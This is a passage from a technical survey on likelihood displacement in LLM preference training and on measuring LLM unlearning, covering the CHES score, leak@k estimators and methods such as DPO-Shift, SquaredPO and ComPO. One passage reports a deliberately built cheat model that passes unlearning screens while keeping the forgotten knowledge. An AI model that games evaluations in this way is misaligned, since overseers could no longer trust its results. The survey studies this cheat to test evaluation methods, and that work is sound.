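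In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) describe a more severe case. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank sets of four answers about driving, using a loss that compares average log probabilities per token. On 600 unseen sets, the model put the best answer first 99.5% of the time, but almost every answer it wrote repeated the meaningless token "textt". The cause was a shift in the hidden embeddings that was nearly the same for every position, prompt and answer. In tests on four collapsed runs, adding only this shift to the original model lowered the log probabilities of both answers by 15 to 65 per token, while the margin between them changed by 0.2 to 2.7 on average.

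Like the margin, ranking accuracy can miss the shift. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked unseen pairs most accurately tended to write the worst answers, judged by how often a reward model preferred them to the original model's answers (rank correlation −0.78). The runs used different losses, so the correlation does not show that better ranking harms any one method. The loss used in most of the runs that collapsed also keeps widening the margin up to about 42 per token, compared with 0.3 for ordinary DPO, and the DPO runs did not collapse.

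Logging the preferred answer's probability is not enough either. When Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on the driving data, the preferred answers became slightly more likely, so by definition there was no displacement. Yet 11 of the 12 samples they saved cycled through forms of the word "crash".

Response length complicates these figures, because longer answers have lower probabilities. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a simulated annotator that favours long texts but chooses between two texts by their raw probabilities, and so picks the short one about 97% of the time. Changes in log probability also depend on length, so a fall of 50 matters far more in a 50-token answer than in a 500-token one.

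Dividing an answer's log probability by its number of tokens makes answers of different lengths comparable, but can hide a change in the few tokens that matter. Suppose the probability of the first word of a 200-token refusal falls from 0.90 to 0.01, while the probabilities of all the other tokens stay the same. The average log probability per token falls by only 0.02, although the model now almost never begins this refusal. It is therefore worth recording the total log probability, the length and the largest change at any single token.

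### Scoring pairs before training

The CHES score predicts which preference pairs will cause displacement. To compute it, one adds up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and does the same for the dispreferred answer. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2,\qquad H^{+}=\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h^+_k,\quad H^{-}=\sum_{k=1}^{|y^-|}h^-_k$$

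A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. Calculating the score requires one pass of the model over the data and no training.

Suppose embeddings have two entries and the preferred answer has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), which has a squared length of 5. Dispreferred answer A has embeddings (1, 0) and (2, 2), which add up to (3, 2). The inner product of the two sums is 8, so the score is 3. Dispreferred answer B has embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 2), which add up to (0, 2). The inner product is 2 and the score is −3, so B is the safer answer to pair with the preferred one. (The first embedding is the same in every case because it depends only on the prompt.)

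Now make B three times as long without changing its average embedding. Its sum becomes (0, 6) and its score rises to 1, although its content points in the same direction as before. This is the length bias seen earlier in UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues correct for it with a normalised version, which replaces the sums with averages:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y^+,y^-)=\frac{\langle H^+,H^-\rangle}{|y^+|\,|y^-|}-\frac{\lVert H^+\rVert^2}{|y^+|^2}$$

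| Dispreferred answer | Tokens | Sum of embeddings | CHES | Normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.75 |
| B | 2 | (0, 2) | −3 | −0.75 |
| B, lengthened | 6 | (0, 6) | 1 | −0.75 |

Razin and colleagues tested the original score on UltraFeedback. For each model, they ranked all the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained the model with DPO in three separate runs on each subset. Each step up in percentile made the change in the preferred answers' log probability worse, from a rise in the lowest subset to a severe fall in the highest. They found similar results with AlpacaFarm data and with IPO. Edit distance and the similarity of the two answers' last hidden embeddings, as described earlier, failed the same test.

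The test leaves some doubt about how much of the score's success comes from length, because a longer dispreferred answer can cause displacement by itself and no baseline ranks pairs by length alone. The normalised score did pick out useful pairs in the refusal experiment, but the preferred answers still lost probability in the filtered data.

CHES ranks pairs but does not predict how far a log probability will fall, and a score of zero does not mark the point where displacement begins. It is computed for each pair separately, so it does not capture interference from other pairs, and it does not show where the probability goes. It also does not apply to gradient ascent or NPO, which have no preferred response.

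### Finding the answers that gained

The simplest way to look for the lost probability is to choose some texts in advance and track their log probabilities during training. Ren and Sutherland did this with rephrasings and shuffled words, and Li and colleagues, in their work on TOFU, did it with groups of likely answers from the original model. This method shows which kinds of answer are gaining probability, but only among the chosen texts. These would not have included "Textt"; the original models typically gave tokens of this kind a log probability 17 to 39 lower than that of the most likely token. A safer approach is to collect candidates from the trained model as well as the original.

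One can check the entire vocabulary at a single position in a text. At each position in the dispreferred answers, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues add up the probability that tokens have lost since the start of training, which they call the released mass. They then calculate the capture, which is the share of this mass that the leading token gained, and the tail, which is the share that went to tokens outside the 10,000 most likely. In the Llama-2 run that collapsed onto "textt", both shares were about 89%.

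A model can have low capture and still write bad answers. After training with SimPO, capture was 0.4%, but a reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the original's only 7% of the time. The probability had spread across many rare tokens, and the model wrote strings of unrelated words. The measures also cover only the next token after a given text, not the complete answers a user would receive.

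Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, produces one complete answer per prompt. Li and colleagues used it as a strict test of unlearning because a fact in the greedy answer can't have appeared by chance through random sampling. The method misses answers that are nearly as likely as the one it produces.

Word overlap is a poor guide to what a model's answers mean. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, a model's response gave Carmen Montenegro's predominant genre as fantasy, when the correct answer is historical fiction. The response repeats most of the reference answer, so it scored 0.8 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap. A comparison of sentence embeddings gave 0.83. A judge model, which is given the question, the reference answer and the response, correctly scored it 0. So did an entailment classifier, a smaller model that predicts whether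 one text implies another.

An evaluation of unlearning should check whether the answer reads naturally as well as whether its meaning has changed. The gradient ascent answer that repeated "always" endlessly scored 0.00 on probability, word overlap and TOFU's own truth ratio, which is the score for perfect forgetting on all three. Li and colleagues therefore have their judge give two ratings from 0 to 5, for how natural the answer is and how far its meaning has moved from the original. An evaluation of preference training should instead check whether the new answer is as good as the preferred one.

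Judges have their own weaknesses. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples, the reference answer lists three themes of an author's books, and the entailment classifier accepted a response that mentioned only two. Whether that counts as a leak depends on which details are sensitive. A judge's verdict also does not show whether a correct answer came from memory or from a good guess.

### Sampling many answers

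Chatbots usually sample their answers, and a user who does not get the desired one can ask again. The measure leak@k captures this risk. If $S_1,\dots,S_k$ are a judge's scores, from 0 to 1, for $k$ independent answers to one question, then

$$\mathrm{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big]$$

When the judge gives only 0 or 1 and each answer leaks independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ answers is $1-(1-p)^k$. A leak rate of 1% gives a 72% chance of at least one leak in 128 answers.

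In practice $p$ is unknown. Suppose one samples $n$ answers, at least as many as $k$, and $c$ of them leak. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick a group of $k$ answers from the $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these groups contain no leak. The estimate is therefore

$$\widehat{\mathrm{leak@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The estimate is unbiased because any group of $k$ picked at random from $n$ independent answers is a set of $k$ independent answers. The chance that the group contains no leak is $(1-p)^k$, so the share of leak-free groups has that value on average. With two leaks in 200 answers, the estimate is 0.01 for $k=1$ and 0.87 for $k=128$. Substituting the observed rate of 1% into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 0.72 for $k=128$, and this method gives values that are too low on average.

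For graded scores, one sorts them from $s_{(1)}$ to $s_{(n)}$, sets $s_{(0)}=0$ and applies the same reasoning at each level:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{leak@}k}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_{(j)}-s_{(j-1)}\big)\left(1-\frac{\binom{j-1}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

The second bracket estimates the chance that the best of $k$ answers scores at least $s_{(j)}$. Taking the highest score in a single batch of $k$ answers would also be unbiased, but noisier. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and repeated the procedure 25 times for one model, the standard deviation was 0.001 for $k=1$ and 0.007 for $k=128$. Generating and scoring the answers to TOFU's 400 forget-set questions took about 40 minutes.

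The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B at temperature 1, with the entailment classifier as judge. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO.

| Model | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.527 | 0.723 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.473 | 0.653 | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.386 | 0.558 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.238 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
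| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.308 | 0.447 | 0.565 | 0.622 |

Repeated sampling finds some right answers by luck, so NPO's excess over the retrained model, which never saw the facts, is better evidence of leftover knowledge than NPO's rise alone. As the number of sampled answers goes from one to 128, NPO's score rises from 0.206 to 0.745 and the retrained model's from 0.169 to 0.622, so the excess grows from 0.037 to 0.123.

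BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model throughout. This is an advantage if the aim is to leak as little as possible, but it goes too far if the aim is to match the retrained model, because BLUR-NPO now produces correct answers less often than a model without the knowledge would by chance.

Reisizadeh and colleagues criticise greedy decoding for hiding leaks, and it does hide some. With NPO, 81% of questions looked safe under greedy decoding, but 10.7% of sampled answers to those questions leaked. However, greedy decoding separates NPO from the retrained model more clearly than a single sampled answer does. The greedy answer leaked for 19.0% of questions with NPO and 8.3% with the retrained model, a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 3.7 points for one sampled answer. For some questions, NPO seems to leave a correct answer as the model's greedy output, whereas the retrained model would produce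 it only by chance.

The estimator would work equally well for preference training, with a judge that detects harmful answers to unsafe prompts. The natural baseline is the model before training, which developers always have.

### Comparing with a retrained model

If a retrained model is available, its probabilities can be compared directly with the unlearned model's by computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token distributions at each position in a chosen text. The divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it reflects gains by any token, including unexpected ones. The result still depends on which texts are chosen.

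Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, show how much that choice matters. They taught nine small models some invented facts, with five random seeds each, and used several methods to remove half of the facts. For each of the 45 combinations, they also trained a reference model on the same data without the facts to be forgotten. Some of the 820 unlearned models closely matched the reference on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings, however, their loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 lower than the reference's, which makes the facts about 17 times as probable. These models had suppressed particular wordings but kept the facts, so the comparison texts need to include paraphrases that no training step has used.

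Retraining is also noisy. When Yang and Yeung trained the same reference model several times, the losses of two versions typically differed by at most 0.93 on nine facts out of ten, and by at most 2.92 in the noisiest model family. Differences smaller than this are not evidence of how well a model has unlearned.

Where retraining is too expensive, Yang and Yeung propose a screen that instead uses the base model from before it learned the facts, together with new invented facts that no model has seen. For each fact, they measure how much the loss has changed from the base model to the unlearned one:

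$$\Delta=\mathrm{loss}_{\mathrm{unlearned}}-\mathrm{loss}_{\mathrm{base}}$$

If $\Delta$ is significantly lower for the forgotten facts than for the unseen ones, the model still contains some information about the forgotten facts. The test needs enough unseen facts to reach significance. With four forgotten facts and four unseen ones, there are only 70 ways to divide the ranks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Testing 20 models at once requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less. With 16 unseen facts, there are 4,845 ways to divide the ranks, so the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.0002.

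The screen rejected the model that had not unlearned anything in all 45 cases and passed the reference model in 44. But passing the screen does not prove that unlearning succeeded. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28% were within 0.93 of the level expected for facts they had never learned. Yang and Yeung also built a deliberate cheat that subtracts 10 from the logits of the forbidden answers and leaves the knowledge intact. It passed the screen in 28 cases, and in 12 of those it also passed every other test of the model's outputs, including comparisons with the reference.

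Fixed thresholds also failed to certify success, since the retrained reference model met all of them in only one of 45 cases. Thresholds based on the reference model's results worked better and certified 38 of the 820 unlearned models, but setting them requires having that model. Without it, the screen can show that unlearning has failed but cannot certify that it has worked.

Even the screen fails on TOFU, where it rejected every unlearned model. It did so because the retrained model's loss on the forgotten answers is only about 0.5 to 2, while the loss on comparable unseen questions is about 8. The facts are partly predictable from the rest of the data, so successful unlearning should not make them look unfamiliar. Yang and Yeung prove that this problem is general. Without a retrained model, two situations can look identical even though the remaining data imply the forgotten fact in only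 one of them. The right level of forgetting differs between the two, so no method that relies on the same observations can get both right.

They also offer a way to recognise such cases, which is to give the base model the supporting evidence in its prompt and check how well it then predicts the fact. In a controlled experiment, the resulting estimate of how much there was to forget had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true value. Hazardous knowledge poses a harder problem, because it usually comes from general training and there may be no earlier version of the model that lacks it.

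### The answers nobody checked

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible answers of 20 tokens, so no list of probes can account for all the probability that has moved. Sampling avoids the need for a list, because the share of harmful answers in a sample estimates the total probability of all harmful answers. But if none of 200 sampled answers to a question leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate a user who asked 128 times would have about an 85% chance of seeing a leak. More samples lower this bound but never bring it to zero, and they cover only the prompts tested, so any measurement of where the probability went is incomplete.

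## Can a preference method keep the preferred answer from falling?

Several methods stop the preferred answer from losing probability on average, or make it lose less than under DPO, but none guarantees this over a whole training run. Most change how strongly the loss raises the preferred answer's probability relative to how strongly it lowers the dispreferred answer's. Others change the penalty for drift, the training data or how each training update is computed.

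### The balance between the two pushes

DPO gives the upward and downward pushes equal weight. Write $d^+$ for the weight that a loss gives to the upward push on the preferred answer and $d^-$ for the weight of the downward push on the dispreferred one. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* derives the changes

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx\eta\left(d^+\lVert g^+\rVert^2-d^-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\right)$$

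$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx\eta\left(d^+\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-d^-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\right)$$

For a given pair, the ratio $d^+/d^-$ alone determines whether each answer's probability rises or falls. In the earlier example, where both answers lose probability, the squared length of the gradient is 1 for the preferred answer and 4 for the dispreferred one, and the inner product of the gradients is 1.5. The preferred answer does not fall if the ratio is at least 1.5, and the dispreferred answer does not rise if the ratio is at most 4/1.5, or 2.67. DPO's ratio is 1, so the preferred answer falls. A ratio of 3 would make both answers more likely.

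### Extra terms for the preferred answer

The simplest way to raise the ratio is to add a supervised term, as Razin and colleagues did in the refusal experiment:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big]$$

SLiC and CPO, two other margin methods, already include a term of this kind. Added to DPO, it makes the ratio

$$\frac{d^+}{d^-}=1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)}$$

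The weight on the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while the weight on the supervised gradient stays at $\lambda$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 0.05, the ratio of the preferred answer's total weight to the rejected answer's starts at 2, which suits the example pair. When $\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})$ reaches 3, the ratio is about 11.5, and a step would raise the probability of both answers.

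DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* in February 2024, acts only when the preferred answer has dropped below its starting level. It subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

DPO gave the same loss, 0.62, whether the preferred answer's probability fell from 0.40 to 0.20 or rose to 0.80, as long as the margin was the same. With its penalty weight $\lambda$ at 0.5, DPO-Positive still gives 0.62 for the rise but 0.79 for the fall, which is worse than the starting value of 0.69. This penalty discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out. If the preferred answer stays at 0.20 and the dispreferred answer drops below about 0.003, the loss is again lower than at the start.

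Both kinds of term work in practice. In the refusal experiment, the preferred answers' log probability fell a lot without the supervised term and rose with it. When *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* compared methods on the TL;DR summaries with Mistral 7B, the preferred answers lost probability under DPO but gained it under DPO-Positive, CPO, SLiC and RRHF, all of which reward the preferred answer directly. Under SimPO, which divides log probabilities by length, the average log probability per token still fell for both the preferred and the rejected answers.

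*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* finds that CPO can overcorrect, raising the likelihood of both the preferred and dispreferred answers, as expected from the growing ratio. This is a drawback for a developer who wants to suppress an unsafe answer.

### Weakening the push on the dispreferred answer

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, leave the upward push alone and shrink the downward one. They multiply the dispreferred answer's part of the loss by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1:

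$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-s\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The ratio of the weights is then $1/s$. The table shows the first step of training on the example pair for different values of $s$, in the same units $C$ as before.

| Factor $s$ | Ratio $d^+/d^-$ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
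|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1 | $-0.50C$ | $-2.50C$ | $+2.00C$ |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | $-0.35C$ | $-2.10C$ | $+1.75C$ |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | $0$ | $-1.17C$ | $+1.17C$ |
| 0.5 | 2 | $+0.25C$ | $-0.50C$ | $+0.75C$ |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | $+0.55C$ | $+0.30C$ | $+0.25C$ |

Raising the preferred answer usually reduces the margin. A theorem by Yang and colleagues describes this trade-off for a single step. Compared with a DPO step from the same parameters, the preferred answer ends up higher by an amount proportional to $(1-s)\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$, and a smoothed measure of how often the model ranks pairs correctly changes in proportion to $(1-s)(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2)$. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback test data, the inner product $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the ranking term was negative for 81.7%.

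The theorem compares DPO-Shift with DPO, not with the model before the step, so it does not rule out a fall in the preferred answer's probability. At $s=0.9$ in the table, the preferred answer still loses probability, but less than under DPO. For pairs with a negative inner product, DPO-Shift leaves the preferred answer with a lower probability than DPO does.

With $s$ at 0.95, perplexity on the preferred answers in the test data was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so each token was on average about four times as likely as under DPO. The quality of the models' own answers improved much less. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rated answers out of 10, DPO scored 6.51 with Llama-3-8B and 6.88 with Qwen2-7B. Of ten fixed values of $s$ from 0.5 to 0.95, three beat DPO with Llama (the best scored 6.74) and none did with Qwen.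 Raising $s$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave Qwen its best score, 7.04.

Yang and colleagues also report higher win rates against DPO, but they showed the judge the dataset's reference answer and asked it to consider how close each response came to that answer. This favours a method that keeps the preferred answers likely. When they tried $s=1.05$, which strengthens the downward push instead of weakening it, Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

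ACPO, the method that Huang and colleagues tested on vision-language models, adjusts the factor during training. With $r(y)$ for the implicit reward of an answer, they set

$$\hat s=\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{r(y^+)-\delta\,(|y^+|+|y^-|)}{r(y^-)},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

where the clamp replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The term $\delta(|y^+|+|y^-|)$ is a target for the difference between the two rewards, and it grows with the length of the answers. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the answers have 200 tokens in total, the target is 20. Rewards of +5 and −10 miss it, so $\hat s$ is 1 and the step is the same as in DPO. Rewards of +5 and −20 exceed it, and $\hat s$ drops to 0.75. At +10 and −20 it is 0.5.

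Huang and colleagues kept $\hat s$ between 0.3 and 0.95 in their experiments, so until a batch meets its target, ACPO is the same as DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95. When they fixed the factor at 0.95 throughout, the preferred answers' implicit reward rose only about half as much as under ACPO. On the POPE test for invented objects, the fixed factor almost matched ACPO with the 14-billion-parameter model (89.00 and 89.22, against 86.89 for DPO). With the 8-billion-parameter model, the fixed factor scored 86.87 and DPO 86.85, while ACPO reached 89.32. The adjustment seems to matter more in the smaller model. ACPO does not guarantee that the preferred answer's probability won't fall, because the formula for $\hat s$ contains rewards and lengths but not the gradients that determine how much weight a pair needs.

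### Measuring the gradients

A method can measure the gradients instead of guessing the right weights. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* suggests setting $d^+/d^-$ to $\lVert g^-\rVert/\lVert g^+\rVert$, the idea behind its normalised variant of preference training. For the example pair this ratio is 2, inside the range from 1.5 to 2.67. To first order, this choice keeps the preferred answer from falling and the dispreferred answer from rising for any pair, because the inner product of the two gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths.

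The paper also outlines a sparse variant, which masks tokens so that the loss acts on fewer of them. In the earlier sentiment example, masking the five shared words would stop the loss from directly lowering their probability and keep the gain for "positive". Training on "positive" could still affect the shared words through shared parameters, and a mask that removed an informative word would weaken the preference signal.

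*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) turns the range of suitable ratios into a test that developers can run during training. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and is positive, the preferred answer does not fall and the dispreferred answer does not rise when

$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g^-\rVert}{\lVert g^+\rVert}\ \le\ \frac{d^+}{d^-}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert g^-\rVert}{\lVert g^+\rVert}$$

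The paper calls this range the disentanglement band. The example pair has a cosine of 0.75 and a length ratio of 2, so its band again runs from 1.5 to 2.67. With the same lengths and a cosine of 0.95, the band would run only from 1.9 to 2.11. The band is narrowest for the most similar pairs, which are also the most prone to displacement.

Reward calibration, the paper's remedy, moves the ratio to the middle of the band, $\lVert g^-\rVert/\lVert g^+\rVert$, which the normalised variant also uses. It multiplies one push and divides the other by the square root of the factor by which the ratio must change. For the example pair under DPO, the ratio has to double, so calibration multiplies the upward push by 1.41 and divides the downward push by 1.41. The preferred answer then gains $0.35C$ instead of losing $0.50C$, and the dispreferred answer loses $0.71C$. The margin grows by about half as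 much as under DPO.

This guarantee would hold only for one infinitesimal step on one pair with exact gradients. In practice, the method estimates gradient lengths from the output layer alone to save computation, and it averages the ratios over recent steps because single batches are noisy. The averaged correction can be wrong for a particular pair, and other pairs in the batch still interfere. In the paper's experiments, calibration often brought training into the band and kept it there, usually after a short initial phase. Training Mistral-7B took about 11.4 hours with calibration, instead of 11.

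The benchmark results are less impressive than they look. With Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six tests from 24.3 to 36.4, but SimPO reached 36.4 without calibration. The uncalibrated DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%. It also matched DDRO, another method in the comparison, to two decimals on three tests, and DDRO scored zero in mathematics. So these seem to be failed runs that calibration rescued. With Qwen2.5-7B, where no run had failed, calibration raised DPO's average only from 44.8 to 45.3.

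Some losses treat the two answers separately instead of comparing them. DIL-BCE pushes the preferred answer up and the dispreferred answer down, and the strength of each push depends only on how far that answer has moved from the reference model. With Mistral-7B, DIL-BCE stayed near the middle of the band and lowered the dispreferred answers without lowering the preferred ones. DDRO also treats the answers separately, but it left the band with Pythia-2.8B. Giving each answer its own term therefore doesn't guarantee that a method stays in the band either, because both terms still act on the same parameters.

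### A different penalty for drift

DPO comes from a problem that penalises drift from the reference model, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes that penalty. An f-divergence measures how far a distribution $p$ is from a distribution $q$ by applying a function $f$, with $f(1)=0$, to the ratio of their probabilities:

$$D_f(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_i q_i\,f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)$$

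The Kullback–Leibler divergence in DPO is the case $f(t)=t\log t$. Other functions lead to a loss of the same shape,

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\right)-\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

provided that the slope $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. Earlier work also required $f$ to be convex, and the paper proves that this is unnecessary.

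Its condition for resisting displacement is that $f$ has its minimum at $t=1$ or above. The reason is that one can derive the same loss from a second problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the data. Suppose $f$ has its only minimum at some $c$ no greater than 1, and some answer outside the data earns at least as high a reward as those in it. Every optimal solution of the second problem then gives each answer in the data at most $c$ times its reference probability. For DPO, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so a preferred answer with a reference probability of 0.40 would end at 0.15 or lower.

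The theorem gives only an upper bound on the preferred answer's probability. Moving the minimum to $t=1$ raises that bound from 0.15 to 0.40, but the probability can still fall to 0.001 without violating it. The theorem also applies to optimal solutions of the second problem and does not establish whether training approaches them. The paper therefore presents its condition as necessary for preventing displacement but does not prove that it is sufficient.

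SquaredPO, the method the paper tests, uses $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at 1. In effect, it divides each answer's $\beta$ by the ratio of that answer's current probability to its reference probability. If the preferred answer's probability halves, its $\beta$ doubles, which the paper describes as a safeguard. But the dispreferred answer's $\beta$ also grows as its probability falls. In the earlier comparison of two outcomes with the same margin, SquaredPO gives a loss of 0.57 when the preferred answer rises to 0.80 and only 0.11 when it falls to 0.20, because the dispreferred answer falls further in the second case.

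SquaredPO may work mainly because it stops pushing the two answers' probabilities apart early. With $\beta$ at 0.01, as in the experiments, it has practically stopped when the dispreferred answer's log probability has fallen by 6 and the preferred answer's is unchanged. At that point, DPO still pushes with 97% of its initial strength.

In the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TL;DR for four epochs (passes through the data). GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those of the original model, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

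| Method | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.8 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| SquaredPO | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.0 |

Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the preferred answers that had lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%. SquaredPO protected the model from the effects of long training, but its summaries were barely better than the starting model's, with a win rate of 51%.

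### Different data, or a different order of training

On-policy data do not reliably keep the preferred answer's probability from falling, although they should reduce squeezing. In the refusal experiment, the models generated both answers in each pair, and the preferred answers still lost most of their probability. Sampling new answers helps most when the two answers in each pair also differ in the quality that matters.

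Another remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and dispreferred answers before DPO, which slowed the squeezing in Ren's test. It should also make the dispreferred answer's gradient smaller, so that it lowers the preferred answer's probability less.

Ren and Sutherland compared models trained this way with models given ordinary SFT and the same amount of DPO. Before DPO, the new models won about 47% of comparisons. With ChatGPT as the judge, they won about 65% after two epochs of DPO, 69% after four and 67% after six. With Claude as the judge, the figures were about 52%, 60% and 54%. The lead shrank between the fourth and sixth epochs with both judges. The protection probably wears off, since DPO eventually makes the dispreferred answers unlikely again. The method is also a poor fit for safety data, because the extra fine-tuning would first teach the model to write the harmful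 answers.

### Trying steps before taking them

ComPO, a method from Chen and colleagues (2026), replaces the gradient for the most troublesome pairs, those whose two answers have log probabilities within 3 of each other under the reference model. It first runs DPO on all the other pairs. Then, for each batch of these close pairs, it tries up to 1,800 small random changes to the output layer, one at a time. A change succeeds if it raises the average log probability of the preferred answers and lowers that of the dispreferred ones. ComPO combines all the changes into one direction, towards the successes and away from the failures, and takes a step only if more than 20% of the changes succeeded. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they compare outcomes without computing a gradient.

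ComPO requires each trial change to raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the dispreferred answer's, which DPO does not require, but it does not check the combined step that it finally takes. In the examples that Chen and colleagues report, the combined step still did both, by small amounts. For one pair with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the preferred answer's log probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728, making it about 3% more likely, and the dispreferred answer's fell from −47.410 to −47.520.

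ComPO also has a convergence theorem, but its central assumption is hard to satisfy. The theorem assumes a hidden objective that is lower after a change exactly when the change counts as a success. Suppose that, compared with the current model A, model B raises the log probabilities of both answers by 1, while model C raises that of the preferred answer by 0.5 and lowers that of the other by 1. Moving between A and B, or between B and C, is not a success in either direction, so the objective must be equal for all three models. But moving from A to C is a success, so the objective must also be lower for C than for A, which is a contradiction. Even where the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that the objective's gradient becomes small at some step.

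On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length, ComPO raised the win rate from 32.6% under DPO to 35.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 24.1% to 26.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The Mistral model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Unlike the filtering in the refusal experiment, ComPO still uses the similar pairs, but it needs many extra passes through the model.

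### Holding the preferred answer steady is not enough

Suppose a method works perfectly by the standard of this section. The preferred answer's probability stays at 0.40, and the dispreferred answer's falls from 0.20 to zero. The total probability of all other answers then rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The preferred answer would have to rise to 0.60 to prevent any increase in that total, but the disentanglement band requires only that it not fall.

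Whether the extra 0.20 does harm depends on which answers receive it, and the losses above contain no term for those answers. With the filtered refusal data, the models refused more often even though their preferred answers had lost probability, which shows how much it matters where the probability goes.

A limit on drift that covers every possible answer would also restrict the unnamed ones. Chen and colleagues describe an online version of ComPO that rejects any step taking the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model above a fixed value. If the divergence on one prompt stayed below 0.1, harmful replies with a starting probability of 1% could rise to about 8% at most. However, the limit applies to the average over prompts, so a single prompt could exceed it. The method would also need the exact divergence, which is impractical to compute for a language model.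 The version they ran estimates the drift from sampled answers and takes smaller steps when the estimate is high, but it doesn't enforce a limit.

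## Can an unlearning method control where probability goes?

Unlearning methods can steer probability away from known restatements of a fact, or towards a chosen set of next tokens. But for language models, they do not guarantee which complete answers will become more likely. Exact formulas for where the probability goes exist only for much simpler models.

### Limiting the push

NPO multiplies each gradient ascent step by the weight given earlier, which shrinks as the model forgets the example. Write $r$ for the target's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The weight is the slope of the loss, $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$, with respect to the target's log probability:

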